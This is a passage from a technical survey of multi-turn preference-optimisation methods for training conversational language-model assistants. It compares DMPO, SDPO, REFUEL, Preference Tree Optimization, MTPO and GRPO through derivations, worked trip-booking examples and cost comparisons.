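The plain sum achieves much of the improvement, and adding φ alone does not help. The differences are small. All the scores for missing details are multiples of 1/36, which suggests 36 test cases. If so, compared with the plain sum, adding φ made the result worse by one case and the full method improved it by four. Jung and colleagues ran each experiment once. They suspect that φ had little effect because their benchmark gives the model a correct history at every turn, so early mistakes cannot affect later turns. Shi and colleagues, whose agents' early mistakes did carry over into later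 turns, report that DMPO beat DPO in most comparisons.

The comparison with supervised training is clearer. Further fine-tuning on the chosen conversations alone also raised the score for missing details, to 0.806, but it lowered the share of correct tool calls from 0.843 to 0.457. Training with the plain sum gave a share of 0.857. Jung and colleagues' pairs include cases where the user gave all the details and the rejected assistant asked anyway, which probably helped prevent needless questions.

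### Objections to DMPO's theory

According to *SDPO*, DMPO counts the discount twice, once in the occupancy measure and again in the judge's sum of rewards. This objection seems weak because the γ^t in the occupancy measure cancels when one divides by the reference policy's occupancy, so the remaining discount comes only from the assumption about the judge. One can doubt that assumption, since a judge who cares whether the flights are right has no obvious reason to discount the turn in which the assistant books them. But removing the discount from the judge's sum would give reply t a weight proportional to T − t, whereas SDPO's loss weights all turns equally.

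The objection to the length normalisation is stronger. *SDPO* points out that DMPO's derivation gives no justification for it except that it makes Z cancel. In effect, the normalisation assumes that the judge compares average reward per turn rather than total reward, so ten turns worth 1 each are no better than two turns worth 1 each. Some judges may decide this way, but Shi and colleagues offer no evidence that they do.

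Shi and colleagues acknowledge that the optimal occupancy may be unattainable. The difficulty is that each history contains the previous one, which ties the occupancy of later turns to that of earlier ones. In conversations of exactly two assistant turns, with γ close to 1, about half of all turns are second turns whatever the policy does. But if every second turn earns a reward of 1 and every first turn earns 0, the formula for the optimal occupancy with β = 1 requires 73% of all turns to be second turns. Shi and colleagues say that no loss can rigorously optimise the objective in general. They regard DMPO as a good approximation that is exact in many cases, but they do not specify which cases.

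### Working backwards from the last turn

Xiong and colleagues keep the KL penalty on the policy at each turn and still arrive at the plain sum. They define the best achievable value of each history by starting at the end. Let R be the final reward. At the last turn, the value of a reply is R. At any earlier turn, it is the average value of the history that the user's next message creates:

Q_opt(s_t, y_t) = E[ V_opt(s_(t+1)) ], averaged over the user's next message

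V_opt(s_t) = β · log Z(s_t), where Z(s_t) = Σ_y π_ref(y | s_t) · exp( Q_opt(s_t, y) / β )

Unlike Q^π and V^π, these quantities describe the best policy and include the cost of departing from the reference. At each history, the choice of a reply is an ordinary single-turn problem with Q_opt as the reward. The solution that DPO uses therefore applies, and rearranging it gives the optimal policy's log-ratio:

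β · ℓ_t = Q_opt(s_t, y_t) − V_opt(s_t)

The partition function that Shi and colleagues could not cancel is thus the value of the history in another form. Suppose first that the user's next message follows with certainty from the conversation so far. Then Q_opt(s_t, y_t) equals V_opt(s_(t+1)), and each log-ratio measures the change in value from one history to the next. For three turns, the sum is

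β · (ℓ_0 + ℓ_1 + ℓ_2) = [V_opt(s_1) − V_opt(s_0)] + [V_opt(s_2) − V_opt(s_1)] + [R − V_opt(s_2)] = R − V_opt(s_0)

The intermediate values cancel within each conversation, so it doesn't matter that the two conversations pass through different histories. This leaves the reward minus the starting value, however many turns there are. Both conversations have the same starting value, so it cancels when they are compared. The plain sum therefore needs no correction for length.

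Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues had earlier proved the same result for the tokens of a single reply, where each step adds a token to the text. Their proof also allows the two outputs to have different lengths.

The result also bears on credit assignment, because the optimal policy has a separate log-ratio for every turn even though the judge gives only one verdict. The log-ratio is positive when a reply is worth more than the history's value and negative when it is worth less. With enough varied pairs, training could in principle recover these differences. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues tested whether DPO does this within a single text by adding two errors, an inflated salary and a management title, to a correct summary of a post about a job offer. The log-ratios of a DPO-trained model dropped at the erroneous words and changed little elsewhere. The researchers call this evidence qualitative,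 and it comes from summaries of a few lines rather than conversations.

### When the user's reply is a matter of luck

If the user's reply is random, Q_opt is the average of several possible values, and the value that follows may be higher or lower than this average. The full result for a conversation of T assistant turns is

β · Σ ℓ_t = R − V_opt(s_0) − C

C = Σ_(t<T−1) ( V_opt(s_(t+1)) − E[ V_opt(s_(t+1)) | s_t, y_t ] )

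C measures how lucky the user's replies were, and is positive when they left the assistant better off than expected. The final reward includes this luck, but the optimal policy's log-ratios do not.

The trip example shows how large the effect can be for one pair. Guessing earns 0.46 on average and asking earns 0.72. Suppose the assistant has no real choices left after the user responds, and we compare a conversation in which the guess was right, with reward 1, to one in which the user got a question and gave up, with reward 0. The reward gap is 1 in favour of guessing. But the guess earned 0.54 more than its average and the question earned 0.72 less, so luck favoured guessing by 1.26. For the optimal policy, the margin is therefore 1 − 1.26 = −0.26, in favour of asking.

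Averaging over many pairs removes some of the error. If the judge follows the Bradley-Terry model with these rewards, guessing wins 43.6% of comparisons, and the loss is lowest at a margin of −0.257, almost the correct value. The error grows when differences in reward are large enough to make the judge nearly certain. With all rewards multiplied by ten, guessing wins 26% of comparisons, and the loss is lowest at a margin of −1.05, while the correct margin is −2.6. With β = 1 and a reference policy that guesses half the time, the trained policy would then ask 74% of the time and the optimal one 93%. This happens because a comparison records only which conversation won, and once the judge is nearly certain, a larger difference in reward barely changes how often the better conversation wins.

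Xiong and colleagues show that, with at least 90% probability, the size of the luck term C is at most four times the square root of the summed variances of the values that follow each reply. They train models to solve mathematics problems with a code interpreter. The same code gives the same output, so C is zero and the plain sum is exact. For chats with a person or another language model, they say their loss is biased and cannot reach the optimal policy. They suggest training a second network to estimate values and subtracting the estimated luck from the margin, but they leave this to future work and note that it makes DPO less distinct from reinforcement learning.

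This answers much of Shi and colleagues' criticism of ETO. If a simulated shop always returns the same page for the same click, the summed loss is correct, even when the conversations differ in length. *LiteCoder-Terminal* repeats the criticism, calling standard DPO mathematically suboptimal over several turns because it ignores the changing state of the environment. But a command line mostly gives the same output for the same commands, and state changes caused by the agent's own actions cause no error. Conversations with people are a harder case, and user simulators fall in between. Suh and colleagues found that language models playing the user respond almost deterministically, so the loss probably has a sounder basis with simulated users than with real ones.

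### Judges who allow for luck

The bias in chats depends on the assumption that the judge rewards outcomes. In *Contrastive Preference Learning*, Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues (2023) assume instead that people judge behaviour by regret, or how far each decision fell short of the best one available. They argue that outcomes alone cannot explain some human preferences. For example, two attempts that both fail to reach a goal earn the same reward, yet people prefer the one that moved towards the goal to the one that moved away.

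Under the regret model, the probability that the judge prefers one conversation depends on the difference between the two conversations' sums of Q_opt(s_t, y_t) − V_opt(s_t). Each term equals β · ℓ_t for the optimal policy, so the summed loss has no luck term and is exact even when the user's replies are random. Hejna and colleagues prove that their method recovers the optimal policy given unlimited preferences that follow this model. They use plain log-probabilities, with an optional discount. *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* (2025) gives a version with a KL penalty, which uses log-ratios against a reference policy instead. Shi and colleagues say that the method is limited to pairs of equal length, but under the regret model there is no partition function that could fail to cancel when the lengths differ.

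In the trip example, a judge who follows the regret model prefers the unlucky question to the lucky guess 56% of the time, while one who looks only at outcomes prefers the guess 73% of the time. The first judge has to know how users generally respond, which a single transcript doesn't show. Song and colleagues label their pairs by task score, so any luck in the environment affects their labels. Human raters could judge either way, depending on whether they are asked if the booking was right or if the assistant behaved sensibly.

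## Comparing only what follows the point where two conversations diverge

Suppose an assistant confirms the dates for a trip to Lisbon, finds a suitable hotel and then books flights on the wrong day. If a judge rejects this conversation, whole-conversation DPO lowers the probability of the confirmation and the hotel search as well as the mistake. *SDPO* calls this training noise and describes a second problem, which arises when the two conversations are sampled separately from the start. The other speaker can behave differently in each, so a higher score may reflect an easier partner instead of better replies.

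Both problems shrink when the two conversations are identical up to a branch point. The shared replies have the same log-ratios in both, so they cancel in the plain sum and only later replies affect the loss. DMPO's weights break this cancellation when the conversations differ in length. With γ = 0.9, the second reply has weight 0.63 in a three-turn chosen conversation and 0.76 in a five-turn rejected one. Training would then make a shared second reply less probable, even though it cannot be the reason one conversation won.

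Comparing conversations that share a history also removes the effect of chance variation in the user's earlier turns. The variance of the final reward is V_before + V_after, where V_before comes from differences in the history at the branch point and V_after from everything later. The gap in reward between two separate conversations has a variance of 2 · (V_before + V_after). For two that share a history, it is 2 · V_after. However, V_before also includes the effects of the assistant's own earlier replies, and a branched pair provides no training signal about those. A method therefore has to branch in the right places. SDPO uses a judge to find the faulty turn, REFUEL picks a turn at random, and Preference Tree Optimization branches at every turn.

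### SDPO: repairing a poor conversation

SDPO stands for segment-level direct preference optimisation. Its developers trained agents for SOTOPIA, a simulated environment in which two characters with private goals talk, for instance to negotiate or to work together. Each conversation receives a score from 0 to 10 for how far the agent achieved its goal and one from −5 to 5 for the relationship between the characters. Building a pair takes five steps:

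1. The agent, already fine-tuned on conversations by GPT-4-turbo, talks to a copy of itself and to GPT-4o. Any conversation with a goal score below 7 becomes a candidate for the rejected side.
2. GPT-4o reads the conversation and picks out a faulty turn, meaning one that matters for the goal and could have been better.
3. Starting from the history just before that turn, the agent and its partner produce five new continuations. The one with the highest goal score becomes the chosen conversation, with the relationship score as second criterion. If it does not beat the original, the developers discard the case.
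4. GPT-4o selects the part of the better continuation that explains its higher score. This segment begins at the faulty turn and ends with one of the agent's messages, and it should leave out pleasantries.
5. A segment of the same length from the original conversation, starting at the same turn, becomes the rejected side.

If the branch point is turn h and each segment has k agent turns, the loss is

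L_SDPO = −log σ( β · Σ_(t=h)^(h+k−1) [ ℓ_t(chosen) − ℓ_t(rejected) ] )

This is the plain sum from whole-conversation DPO, truncated at both ends. The final dataset had 1,019 pairs, and 89% of the segments had a length of three. The reported lengths are all odd, which suggests that they count both speakers' messages. A typical segment would then contain two replies by the agent, with one message from the other speaker between them.

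GPT-4o located most faults early in the conversation. It chose what appears to be the agent's first message in 30% of cases and the second in another 48%. Branching at the first message is little different from sampling a new conversation, so these pairs gain little from a shared history.

Three of the developers each checked 40 pairs to see how reliably the faults had been located. On average they judged 27.3 of the locations correct, 10.7 ambiguous and 2 wrong. They usually called a location ambiguous when it was a reasonable choice but they could not tell whether it was the best one.

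There may not always be one turn that decides the outcome. *BranPO* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that answer questions by searching for evidence over several turns. It cut each attempt off just before the final answer and sampled 32 new endings. The share of questions with at least one correct ending was 10 to 25% higher than the success rate of a single attempt. Thirty-two tries would raise this share in almost any system, but the result shows that an agent can recover from a flawed history. *BranPO* therefore looks for branch points backwards from the end. On hard questions, or when the first attempt failed, it steps back one turn at a time until a new continuation has the opposite outcome or the budget runs out.

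SDPO uses the best of five continuations, so a continuation can also win by luck. If the agent's replies made no difference and scores never tied, the best of five new continuations would still beat a randomly chosen original five times out of six. A win by chance is even more likely in SDPO because its originals are conversations that went badly. The shared history makes the partner's behaviour identical before the faulty turn, but choosing the best continuation favours those in which the partner was accommodating afterwards.

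### Why SDPO needs segments of equal length

The requirement that both segments have the same length comes from SDPO's derivation. The derivation borrows DMPO's occupancy measure, so the reward of every turn contains the same term, β · log Z. *SDPO* assumes that the judge compares undiscounted sums of these rewards. For a chosen segment of k_c turns and a rejected segment of k_r turns, the difference between the sums contains (k_c − k_r) · β · log Z. This term is zero when the lengths match, which makes DMPO's length normalisation unnecessary.

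The last step of the derivation is less sound. As with whole conversations, undiscounted sums of these rewards give earlier replies more weight, but SDPO's loss weights all replies equally.

The argument of Xiong and colleagues is a better justification for the loss. If the partner's responses involve no chance, the log-ratios in a segment add up to the change in value between its first history and its last. Both segments start from the same history, so the margin equals the difference in value between their final histories, whether or not the segments are equal in length. The loss therefore depends on the chosen conversation already being in a better position when its segment ends, which is plausible if the omitted messages are mostly pleasantries. If the partner's responses are random, the sum also includes the luck term described earlier for every response inside the segment.

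Equal lengths may still help in practice. In SDPO's experiments, training collapsed when the rejected segments were longer than the chosen ones. If every rejected segment has more turns, lowering all log-ratios by the same amount widens every margin, so the model can reduce its loss by making all its responses less probable. When the chosen segments are longer, the model can instead reduce its loss by making all its responses more probable, but this soon reaches a limit because no probability can exceed 1.

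### REFUEL: regressing the relative future

Gao and colleagues call their method REFUEL, for "regressing the relative future". It needs no judge to find mistakes. In each round, the current policy π_old generates the data as follows:

1. The software draws a conversation length H and a turn h between 1 and H at random.
2. The policy talks to a user simulator for H turns.
3. The software returns to the history s_h. The policy writes a second reply there and continues with the simulator to turn H.
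4. A reward model scores both complete conversations.

The policy then learns to make the difference between the two replies' log-ratios match the difference between the two scores. The loss comes from a familiar objective, applied at a single history:

E[ Q^(π_old)(s_h, y) ] − β · KL( π(· | s_h) ‖ π_old(· | s_h) )

Gao and colleagues write the strength of the penalty as 1/η instead of β. The objective has the same form as the one for single replies, with the Q-value as the reward and π_old as the reference policy, so it has the same kind of solution:

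π_new(y | s_h) = π_old(y | s_h) · exp( Q^(π_old)(s_h, y) / β ) / Z(s_h)

As in DPO, taking logarithms and comparing y with a second reply y′ to the same history makes Z(s_h) cancel. With ℓ(y) as the log-ratio of the new policy to the old one,

β · [ ℓ(y) − ℓ(y′) ] = Q^(π_old)(s_h, y) − Q^(π_old)(s_h, y′)

The right-hand side is unknown, but each rollout supplies an estimate. If r is the final reward of the conversation that continued from y, and r′ that of the one that continued from y′, their averages over many rollouts are the two Q-values by definition. The average of r − r′ is therefore exactly the difference in Q-values, which is what makes it an unbiased estimate. REFUEL puts it into a squared error:

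L_REFUEL = ( β · [ ℓ(y) − ℓ(y′) ] − ( r − r′ ) )²

A single rollout can be far from the average, but this does not change the solution. The expected squared error equals the squared distance from the true difference plus the variance of r − r′, and the trained policy does not affect that variance.

In the trip example, the reward for asking minus the reward for guessing is 0.5 (72% of the time), −0.4 (18%), −0.1 (8%) or −1 (2%). The average is 0.26, the difference between the Q-values of 0.72 and 0.46. An old policy that asks 25% of the time would move to 30% with β = 1, or to 82% with β = 0.1. These Q-values assume that the old policy finishes the conversation, so they become outdated once the policy's later replies improve. REFUEL therefore repeats the process with fresh conversations.

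The size of the reward gap matters, as well as its sign. Suppose reply A always leads to a reward of 0.5, and reply B leads to 0.6 with probability 0.7 and to 0 otherwise. B wins 70% of the comparisons but earns only 0.42 on average. DPO with one rollout per reply, and the higher-scoring reply labelled as preferred, would favour B, whereas REFUEL would favour A. REFUEL also avoids the luck term that biases whole-conversation DPO, because the messages after the branching reply affect only the regression target. Gao and colleagues point out that the same pairs would work with any single-turn preference method, but a method that keeps only the winner loses this protection. The estimate is unbiased only for the reward model and the simulated user, so errors in either carry over to the policy.

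### REFUEL's guarantee

The theorem of Gao and colleagues compares the trained policies with some other policy π*, which need not be the best one possible. It rests on two assumptions:

- Accurate regression: in every round, the squared difference between β · [ ℓ(y) − ℓ(y′) ] and the true difference in Q-values is at most ε, averaged over the histories and replies that the current policy produces.
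- Coverage: in every round, π* is at most C_s times as likely as the current policy to reach any given history, and at most C_y times as likely to give any particular reply there.

If training starts from a uniformly random policy and uses a suitable β, then after M rounds at least one of the policies π_m satisfies

J(π*) − J(π_m) ≤ O( H · √(1/M) + H · √( C_s · C_y · ε ) )

J is a policy's average final reward and H is the number of turns. More rounds shrink the first term, but only more accurate regression or better coverage shrinks the second. If π* relies on replies that the current policy would almost never give, C_y is very large and the theorem's guarantee is very weak. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that such methods cannot explore strategically.

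The bound describes how errors accumulate but is of little use as a forecast. In the proof, the first term also contains √(ln Y), where Y is the number of possible replies. For replies of 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000, ln Y is about 1,150. The experiment with a simulated user ran for two rounds and started from an instruction-tuned Llama model, whose replies are far from uniformly random.

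Gao and colleagues also prove that learning differences between Q-values requires less of the model than learning the Q-values themselves. In their example, two actions each have a reward of 1, and a simple model cannot represent 1 for both but can easily represent the difference, which is zero. The model never has to learn the part of a Q-value that depends only on the history, such as how difficult the user's request is. REFUEL also uses less memory than actor-critic methods, a common form of reinforcement learning, because it does not train a second network to estimate values.

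### Preference Tree Optimization: branching at every turn

Baruch, Butman and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Tree Optimization*, trained a counselling agent for motivational interviewing, in which the counsellor helps people find their own reasons to change. GPT-3.5 played 96 patients with problems such as smoking. In a separate role, it also filled in two questionnaires about each conversation, and the average of the answers served as the score. The method does the following at every turn:

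1. The policy writes N candidate replies.
2. After each candidate, the patient and the policy take turns to write K further messages.
3. GPT-3.5 scores each of the N resulting conversations.
4. The replies with the highest and lowest scores become the chosen and rejected sides of a pair. The messages simulated after them do not enter the training data.
5. The conversation moves on with the best reply and a fresh response from the patient.

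Baruch and colleagues drop pairs whose scores differ by less than 0.1, train on the rest with ordinary DPO, and repeat the process with the updated policy. They tried K = 0 and K = 5 but do not report N. With K = 0, the judge sees no reaction from the patient, so the method reduces to training one reply at a time. With K = 5, the judge sees three messages from the patient and two from the counsellor.

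Unlike REFUEL's reward difference, these scores are biased estimates of Q-values, because the look-ahead usually stops before the conversation ends. A reply whose benefit appears ten messages later gets no credit for it. Each candidate also has only one look-ahead, so the choice of the best and worst of N depends partly on luck in the simulations as well as on the quality of the replies. The threshold of 0.1 does little to prevent this, since scores for complete conversations with the untrained model had a standard deviation of 0.74, although part of that reflects differences between patients.

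Step 5 also affects the histories. The policy writes every reply in them, but each is the best of N, so the training conversations go better than those where the policy gets only one attempt per turn. The training data may therefore include too few of the awkward situations that the policy's average replies create.

SDPO's loss covers several turns after the branch, whereas REFUEL and Preference Tree Optimization train only the branching reply. SDPO can therefore reinforce a good reply together with the follow-up that made it work, but it must again spread one preference judgement over several turns. The other two methods train follow-up replies using pairs that branch later in the conversation. They also need no assumption about segment lengths, since each side of a pair contains one reply to the same history.

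None of the three removes the user's luck after the branch from an individual label. Long, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Agent Co-Training for Health Coaching via Implicit Adversarial Preference Optimization*, reduce it by branching on the client's side too. Their coach writes three candidate replies, the simulated client gives three responses to each, and both sides branch once more in the same way, which produces 81 endings. A judge scores every coach reply on three aspects of motivational interviewing. The Q-value of a reply is its own score plus the discounted average of the Q-values below it:

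Q(reply) = score(reply) + γ · average Q of the client responses that follow

A client response has no score of its own, so its Q-value is the discounted average for the coach replies that follow it. Averaging over three client responses cuts the variance from the client's response to a third of what it would be with one. A pair of replies enters the training data only if one is at least as good as the other on all three aspects and better on at least one. Long and colleagues also train the client on the reversed preferences, so that it learns to give responses the coach handles badly.

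### Training on every stretch of a conversation

*Affective Flow Language Model for Emotional Support Conversation* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses branches without choosing a single segment or reply. At each turn, its policy selects one of eight support strategies, such as asking for clarification or validating an emotion, and another model writes a reply that follows it. A tree search tries different sequences of strategies with a simulated user. Each node is a dialogue prefix, the conversation up to that point, and the search estimates its value from the scores of later replies.

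Every prefix s then receives a positive quantity called its flow, F(s), which is the search's value estimate multiplied by a learned factor. Training pushes the flow of a later prefix towards the flow of an earlier one times the probabilities of the strategies a_i chosen in between:

F(s_n) = F(s_m) · Π_(m≤i<n) π(a_i | s_i)

The loss is the sum, over every subpath, of the squared difference between the logarithms of the two sides. A subpath is any stretch from one prefix to a later one, so a conversation with ten strategy choices has 10 × 11 / 2 = 55 subpaths. Each choice therefore appears in many terms, over both short and long spans.

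If the equation holds everywhere and the flow at the end of each conversation equals its reward, the policy chooses each strategy in proportion to the total reward reachable through it. Two strategies with totals of 3 and 1 would have probabilities of 75% and 25%. Zou and colleagues value this because it keeps several successful approaches in use. But the total also grows with the number of branches, so a strategy can gain probability just because the search explored it more. The training loss also has no term that ties the final flow to the reward. Since the factor in F(s) is learned together with the policy, training could adjust that factor to offset a mismatch that the policy should correct.

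### The cost of generating the conversations

In a conversation with ten assistant turns where the user's opening message is given, the assistant writes 10 messages and the simulator writes 9, for a total of 19. A second continuation from turn h adds 21 − 2h messages, or 10 on average if every turn is equally likely to be the branch point. The table applies this example to each method, with N = 3 for Preference Tree Optimization and look-aheads near the end allowed to run past turn ten.

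| Method | Messages generated | Pairs | Messages per pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two separate conversations | 2 × 19 = 38 | 1 | 38 |
| SDPO | 19 + 5 × 10 = 69 | at most 1 | 69 or more |
| REFUEL | 19 + 10 = 29 | 1 | 29 |
| Preference Tree Optimization, K = 0 | 10 × 3 + 9 = 39 | up to 10 | 3.9 or more |
| Preference Tree Optimization, K = 5 | 10 × 3 × 6 + 9 = 189 | up to 10 | 18.9 or more |

REFUEL needs the fewest messages per conversation because its first rollout serves as both the shared history and one side of the pair. SDPO needs more messages than the table shows. If the fault lies in the second turn, as it most often did, the five continuations bring the total to 19 + 5 × 17 = 104 messages. SDPO also generates messages for conversations that it then ignores because they are good enough. It needs about eight calls to a judge per pair (six to score conversations, one to find the fault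 and one to select the segment), while REFUEL needs two scores.

With look-ahead, Preference Tree Optimization generates the most messages per conversation but fewer per pair than REFUEL. But its ten pairs all come from one conversation with one simulated user, so they are less varied than ten REFUEL pairs. It also needs 30 scores from the judge.

The search used by Zou and colleagues requires a similar amount of generation. A small test tree with ten simulations took 20 calls to the model that writes the supportive replies and 20 to the simulated user. Their default settings double the number of simulations and look three steps ahead instead of one, which by the same arithmetic gives about 160 messages per tree. The whole search took 91,500 calls and roughly 126 million tokens, while the training that followed took 5.6 GPU-hours, about the same as DPO.

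Longer look-aheads quickly require many more messages. If Preference Tree Optimization continued all three candidates to the end at every turn, the ten-turn conversation would require 309 messages, and the number would grow with the square of the conversation's length. REFUEL avoids this growth by sampling one turn per conversation. Long and colleagues branch on both sides, which takes 120 messages for two turns each by coach and client. Continuing to branch three ways through ten turns on each side would produce about 3.5 billion endings.

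## Learning a judge of conversations and training against it by reinforcement learning

The methods described so far train the policy directly on preference pairs. The pairs can instead train a judge, which then scores new conversations during reinforcement learning. This lets developers use one set of labels to train on as many new conversations as their compute allows. But the policy learns to raise the judge's score, which may be wrong for conversations unlike the labelled ones.

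### Multi-turn RLHF

The simplest version applies the older RLHF recipe to finished conversations. In the form that Lang and colleagues analyse, developers fit a Bradley-Terry reward r to pairs of complete transcripts, and the policy pays the KL penalty at every turn. The Q-value of a reply is

Q(s_h, y_h) = E[ r(finished conversation) − β · Σ_(i≥h) KL(s_i) ]

KL(s_i) is the divergence between the policy and the reference policy at history s_i, and the average covers all the ways the conversation might continue.

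The judge needs only the finished transcript, because the Q-values estimate how each earlier turn affects its final judgement. They also average over the user's possible responses, so this objective has no luck term like the one that biases whole-conversation DPO. Lang and colleagues prove that, with exact Q-values, the policy converges to the best one for the learned reward. How good that policy is depends on how well a single reward can describe people's preferences.

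### Preferences that no reward can represent

Suppose three conversations about the Lisbon trip end in a quick booking (A), a cheap one (B) and a comfortable one (C). From best to worst, a third of people rank them A, B, C; another third B, C, A; and the rest C, A, B. Each person's ranking is consistent, yet two-thirds of people prefer A to B, two-thirds B to C, and two-thirds C to A. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2025) starts from this pattern, known as the Condorcet paradox.

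Suppose A is preferred to B, B to C, and C to A, each two-thirds of the time. No reward function can match these preferences, because it would need r(A) > r(B) > r(C) > r(A). In the Bradley-Terry model, a two-thirds preference corresponds to a reward gap of ln 2, or about 0.69. The three gaps would add up to 2.08, but gaps around a loop must add up to zero. Liu and colleagues prove that, if there are no ties, some reward function agrees with every majority preference if and only if the preferences contain no such cycle.

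A reward model can still be fitted to these preferences, but the rewards it learns depend on which conversations the labellers compared. If the labels cover all three pairs equally, the best fit gives A, B and C the same reward. If they cover only A against B and B against C, the fitted model gives A a reward 1.39 higher than C's and predicts that 80% of people prefer A to C, when only a third do.

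It is less clear how often cycles matter. Liu and colleagues found in a simulation that about 6% of all possible mixtures of rankings over three replies produced a cycle. They also prove that, with at least three labellers and randomly drawn rankings, the probability of a cycle approaches 1 exponentially fast as the number of replies grows. But most comparisons can still be consistent when there is only one cycle among many replies.

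Labels from language models can also contain cycles. Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, asked two models to compare single replies in groups of three. GPT-4-Turbo's preferences were inconsistent for 4 to 8% of instructions and GPT-3.5-Turbo's for 21 to 23%, partly because the order of the replies affected the verdict. Averaging GPT-4-Turbo's verdicts over all instructions left no cycles among the 20 systems. Some cycles in synthetic labels are therefore probably errors by the judge, and a method that represents cycles faithfully also preserves these errors.

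### The equilibrium that MTPO seeks

Lang and colleagues call their main algorithm multi-turn preference optimisation, the same name as the field, so the abbreviation MTPO refers only to the algorithm. It replaces the reward with a preference model, which takes two finished conversations and estimates the probability that the judge prefers the first. Let P(π ≻ π′) be this probability averaged over conversations from two policies. The aim is a policy that does as well as possible against its most difficult opponent:

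π_eq = argmax_π min_π′ P(π ≻ π′)

This is a Nash equilibrium, in which neither player can gain by changing strategy. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) introduced the objective for single replies. In the example, a policy that always produces A loses two-thirds of its comparisons against one that always produces C. A policy that produces each conversation a third of the time wins half its comparisons against any opponent, so it is the equilibrium. RLHF with equal rewards leaves the reference policy unchanged. If the reference policy produces A 80% of the time and B and C 10% each, it wins only 38% of comparisons against a policy that always produces C.

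Liu and colleagues value such mixtures because they preserve minority preferences. But a random mixture gives many people a booking they did not want. In a conversation, the assistant can ask each user whether speed, price or comfort matters most, then book their first choice. The cycle in this example comes from pooling people with different goals, so giving the judge each user's goal would remove it.

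MTPO adds the usual penalty for both players:

P_β(π ≻ π′) = P(π ≻ π′) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref) + β · KL(π′ ‖ π_ref)

Each divergence here covers whole conversations and equals the expected sum of the divergences at the assistant's turns. With the penalty, the game has exactly one equilibrium, in which both players use the same policy.

### Why the opponent starts at the beginning

In symbols, the Q-value of a reply against an opponent π′ is

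Q^(π,π′)(s_h, y_h) = E[ P(finished conversation ≻ π′) − β · Σ_(i≥h) KL(s_i) ]

The opponent starts from the opening prompt rather than from s_h. Suppose the assistant's first reply has either annoyed or pleased the user. If an opponent with the same policy started from the same history, each side would win half the comparisons either way. Leaving the penalty aside, both histories would have a value of 0.5, and training would not discourage the annoying reply. Against an opponent that starts from the opening prompt, the assistant might win 20% of comparisons after the annoying reply and 70% after the pleasing one, so training would favour the pleasing reply.

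Lang and colleagues also prove that the difference between two policies' results against a third policy is a sum of differences at individual histories. The algorithm can therefore improve whole conversations by improving the policy one history at a time.

### The update rule and its guarantee

In each round m, the policy π_m plays against itself. The update then takes the form

π_(m+1)(y | s) ∝ π_ref(y | s)^(β·η) · π_m(y | s)^(1−β·η) · exp( η · Q^(π_m,π_m)(s, y) )

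where ∝ means that the right-hand side still needs scaling so that the probabilities add up to 1. The first factor pulls the policy towards the reference policy, the second keeps it near its previous version, and the third favours replies with high Q-values. The learning rate, η = 2 / (β · (m + 2)), shrinks over time.

In the eighth round, η is 2. Suppose β is 0.1, the reference policy asks for dates with probability 0.2, and the current policy asks with probability 0.4. If the Q-values are 0.6 for asking and 0.4 for guessing, the new policy asks with probability 0.45. Without the pull towards the reference policy, it would ask with probability 0.50.

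The theorem bounds the distance between the current policy and the equilibrium:

KL(π_eq ‖ π_m) ≤ 32 · H / (m + 1) · max( 1/β², H² · (ln p_min)² )

H is the number of turns and p_min is the smallest non-zero probability that the reference policy gives to any reply. The guarantee applies to the latest policy, whereas the theorem for REFUEL covers only the best policy from any round. But the guarantee assumes exact Q-values at every history, and its constants are enormous for a language model. For ten turns of 100 tokens each, a vocabulary of 100,000 and β = 0.1, the bound falls below 5 only after about eight billion rounds. The reference policy is already within 5 of the equilibrium, because the equilibrium cannot lose to the reference policy in the penalised game, which limits its divergence to 1/(2β) = 5. The theorem shows that the procedure converges, but it does not predict how long training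 will take.

### What the practical version leaves out

For real models, Lang and colleagues first train the preference model on existing pairs. During reinforcement learning, the current policy produces two conversations for each prompt, and the preference model compares them. A second network, the critic, estimates the value V of each history. The advantage A = Q − V measures how much better a reply is than the policy's usual one. The policy then minimises −A · log π(y | s) plus the reference penalty. The critic gives one value per turn rather than one per token, matching the theory, which treats a whole reply as a single action.

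This version omits the factor that keeps the policy close to its previous version. Lang and colleagues argue that the reference penalty already provides some stability, but they expect the missing factor would help. This version also replaces the exact Q-values with estimates from a critic and a few samples. The preference model is not updated during training, so the policy can at best approach the equilibrium for that model, which may differ from the equilibrium for the people or system whose judgements the model learned.

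A variant, MTPO-τ, uses a mixture of the current and reference policies to generate conversations. It did better in the paper's experiments, perhaps because a policy that has become nearly deterministic produces two similar conversations, so comparing them teaches it little. The mixture takes more computing resources because the software has to keep an additional policy.

### OMPO: a verdict at every turn

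Wu, Viano and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Step Alignment as Markov Games*, also look for an equilibrium, but their judge compares the two conversations after every turn, and each player tries to maximise the sum of its preference probabilities. Their faster algorithm, OMPO, uses an "optimistic" update, which doubles the latest preference signal and subtracts the previous one to anticipate the next signal, assuming the trend continues. To reach a policy against which no opponent can gain more than ε, it needs a number of updates proportional to 1/ε instead of 1/ε². In small grid worlds where exact calculation was possible, OMPO needed about 100 updates and their basic algorithm, MPO, needed about 2,000.

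The gain for a language model was much smaller. On a multi-turn benchmark scored from 1 to 10, a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model scored 6.22 before training, 6.73 after three rounds of MPO and 6.78 after three rounds of OMPO. To save computation, Wu and colleagues estimated each Q-value from the preference for the immediate reply alone, which leaves out later turns. Including them gave a similar final win rate. Later turns may have mattered little in these conversations, or the preference model may have been too small to measure their effect.

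### Group-relative training with simulated users

In 2025 and 2026, a method without a critic became common. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) samples several complete conversations from the same starting task and compares each one's reward with the group's average:

A_i = (R_i − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Every token that the assistant wrote in conversation i receives the advantage A_i. Suppose four attempts at the trip request earn 0.9, 0.9, 0.4 and 0. The assistant asked for the dates in the first two and guessed them in the third. It also asked in the fourth, but the user gave up. The advantages are 0.93, 0.93, −0.40 and −1.46. The question in the fourth attempt gets the strongest push downwards, but the advantages of the three attempts that asked sum to +0.40, compared with −0.40 for the guess. The update also clips the ratio between each token's new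 and old probability, which limits how far one batch can move the policy.

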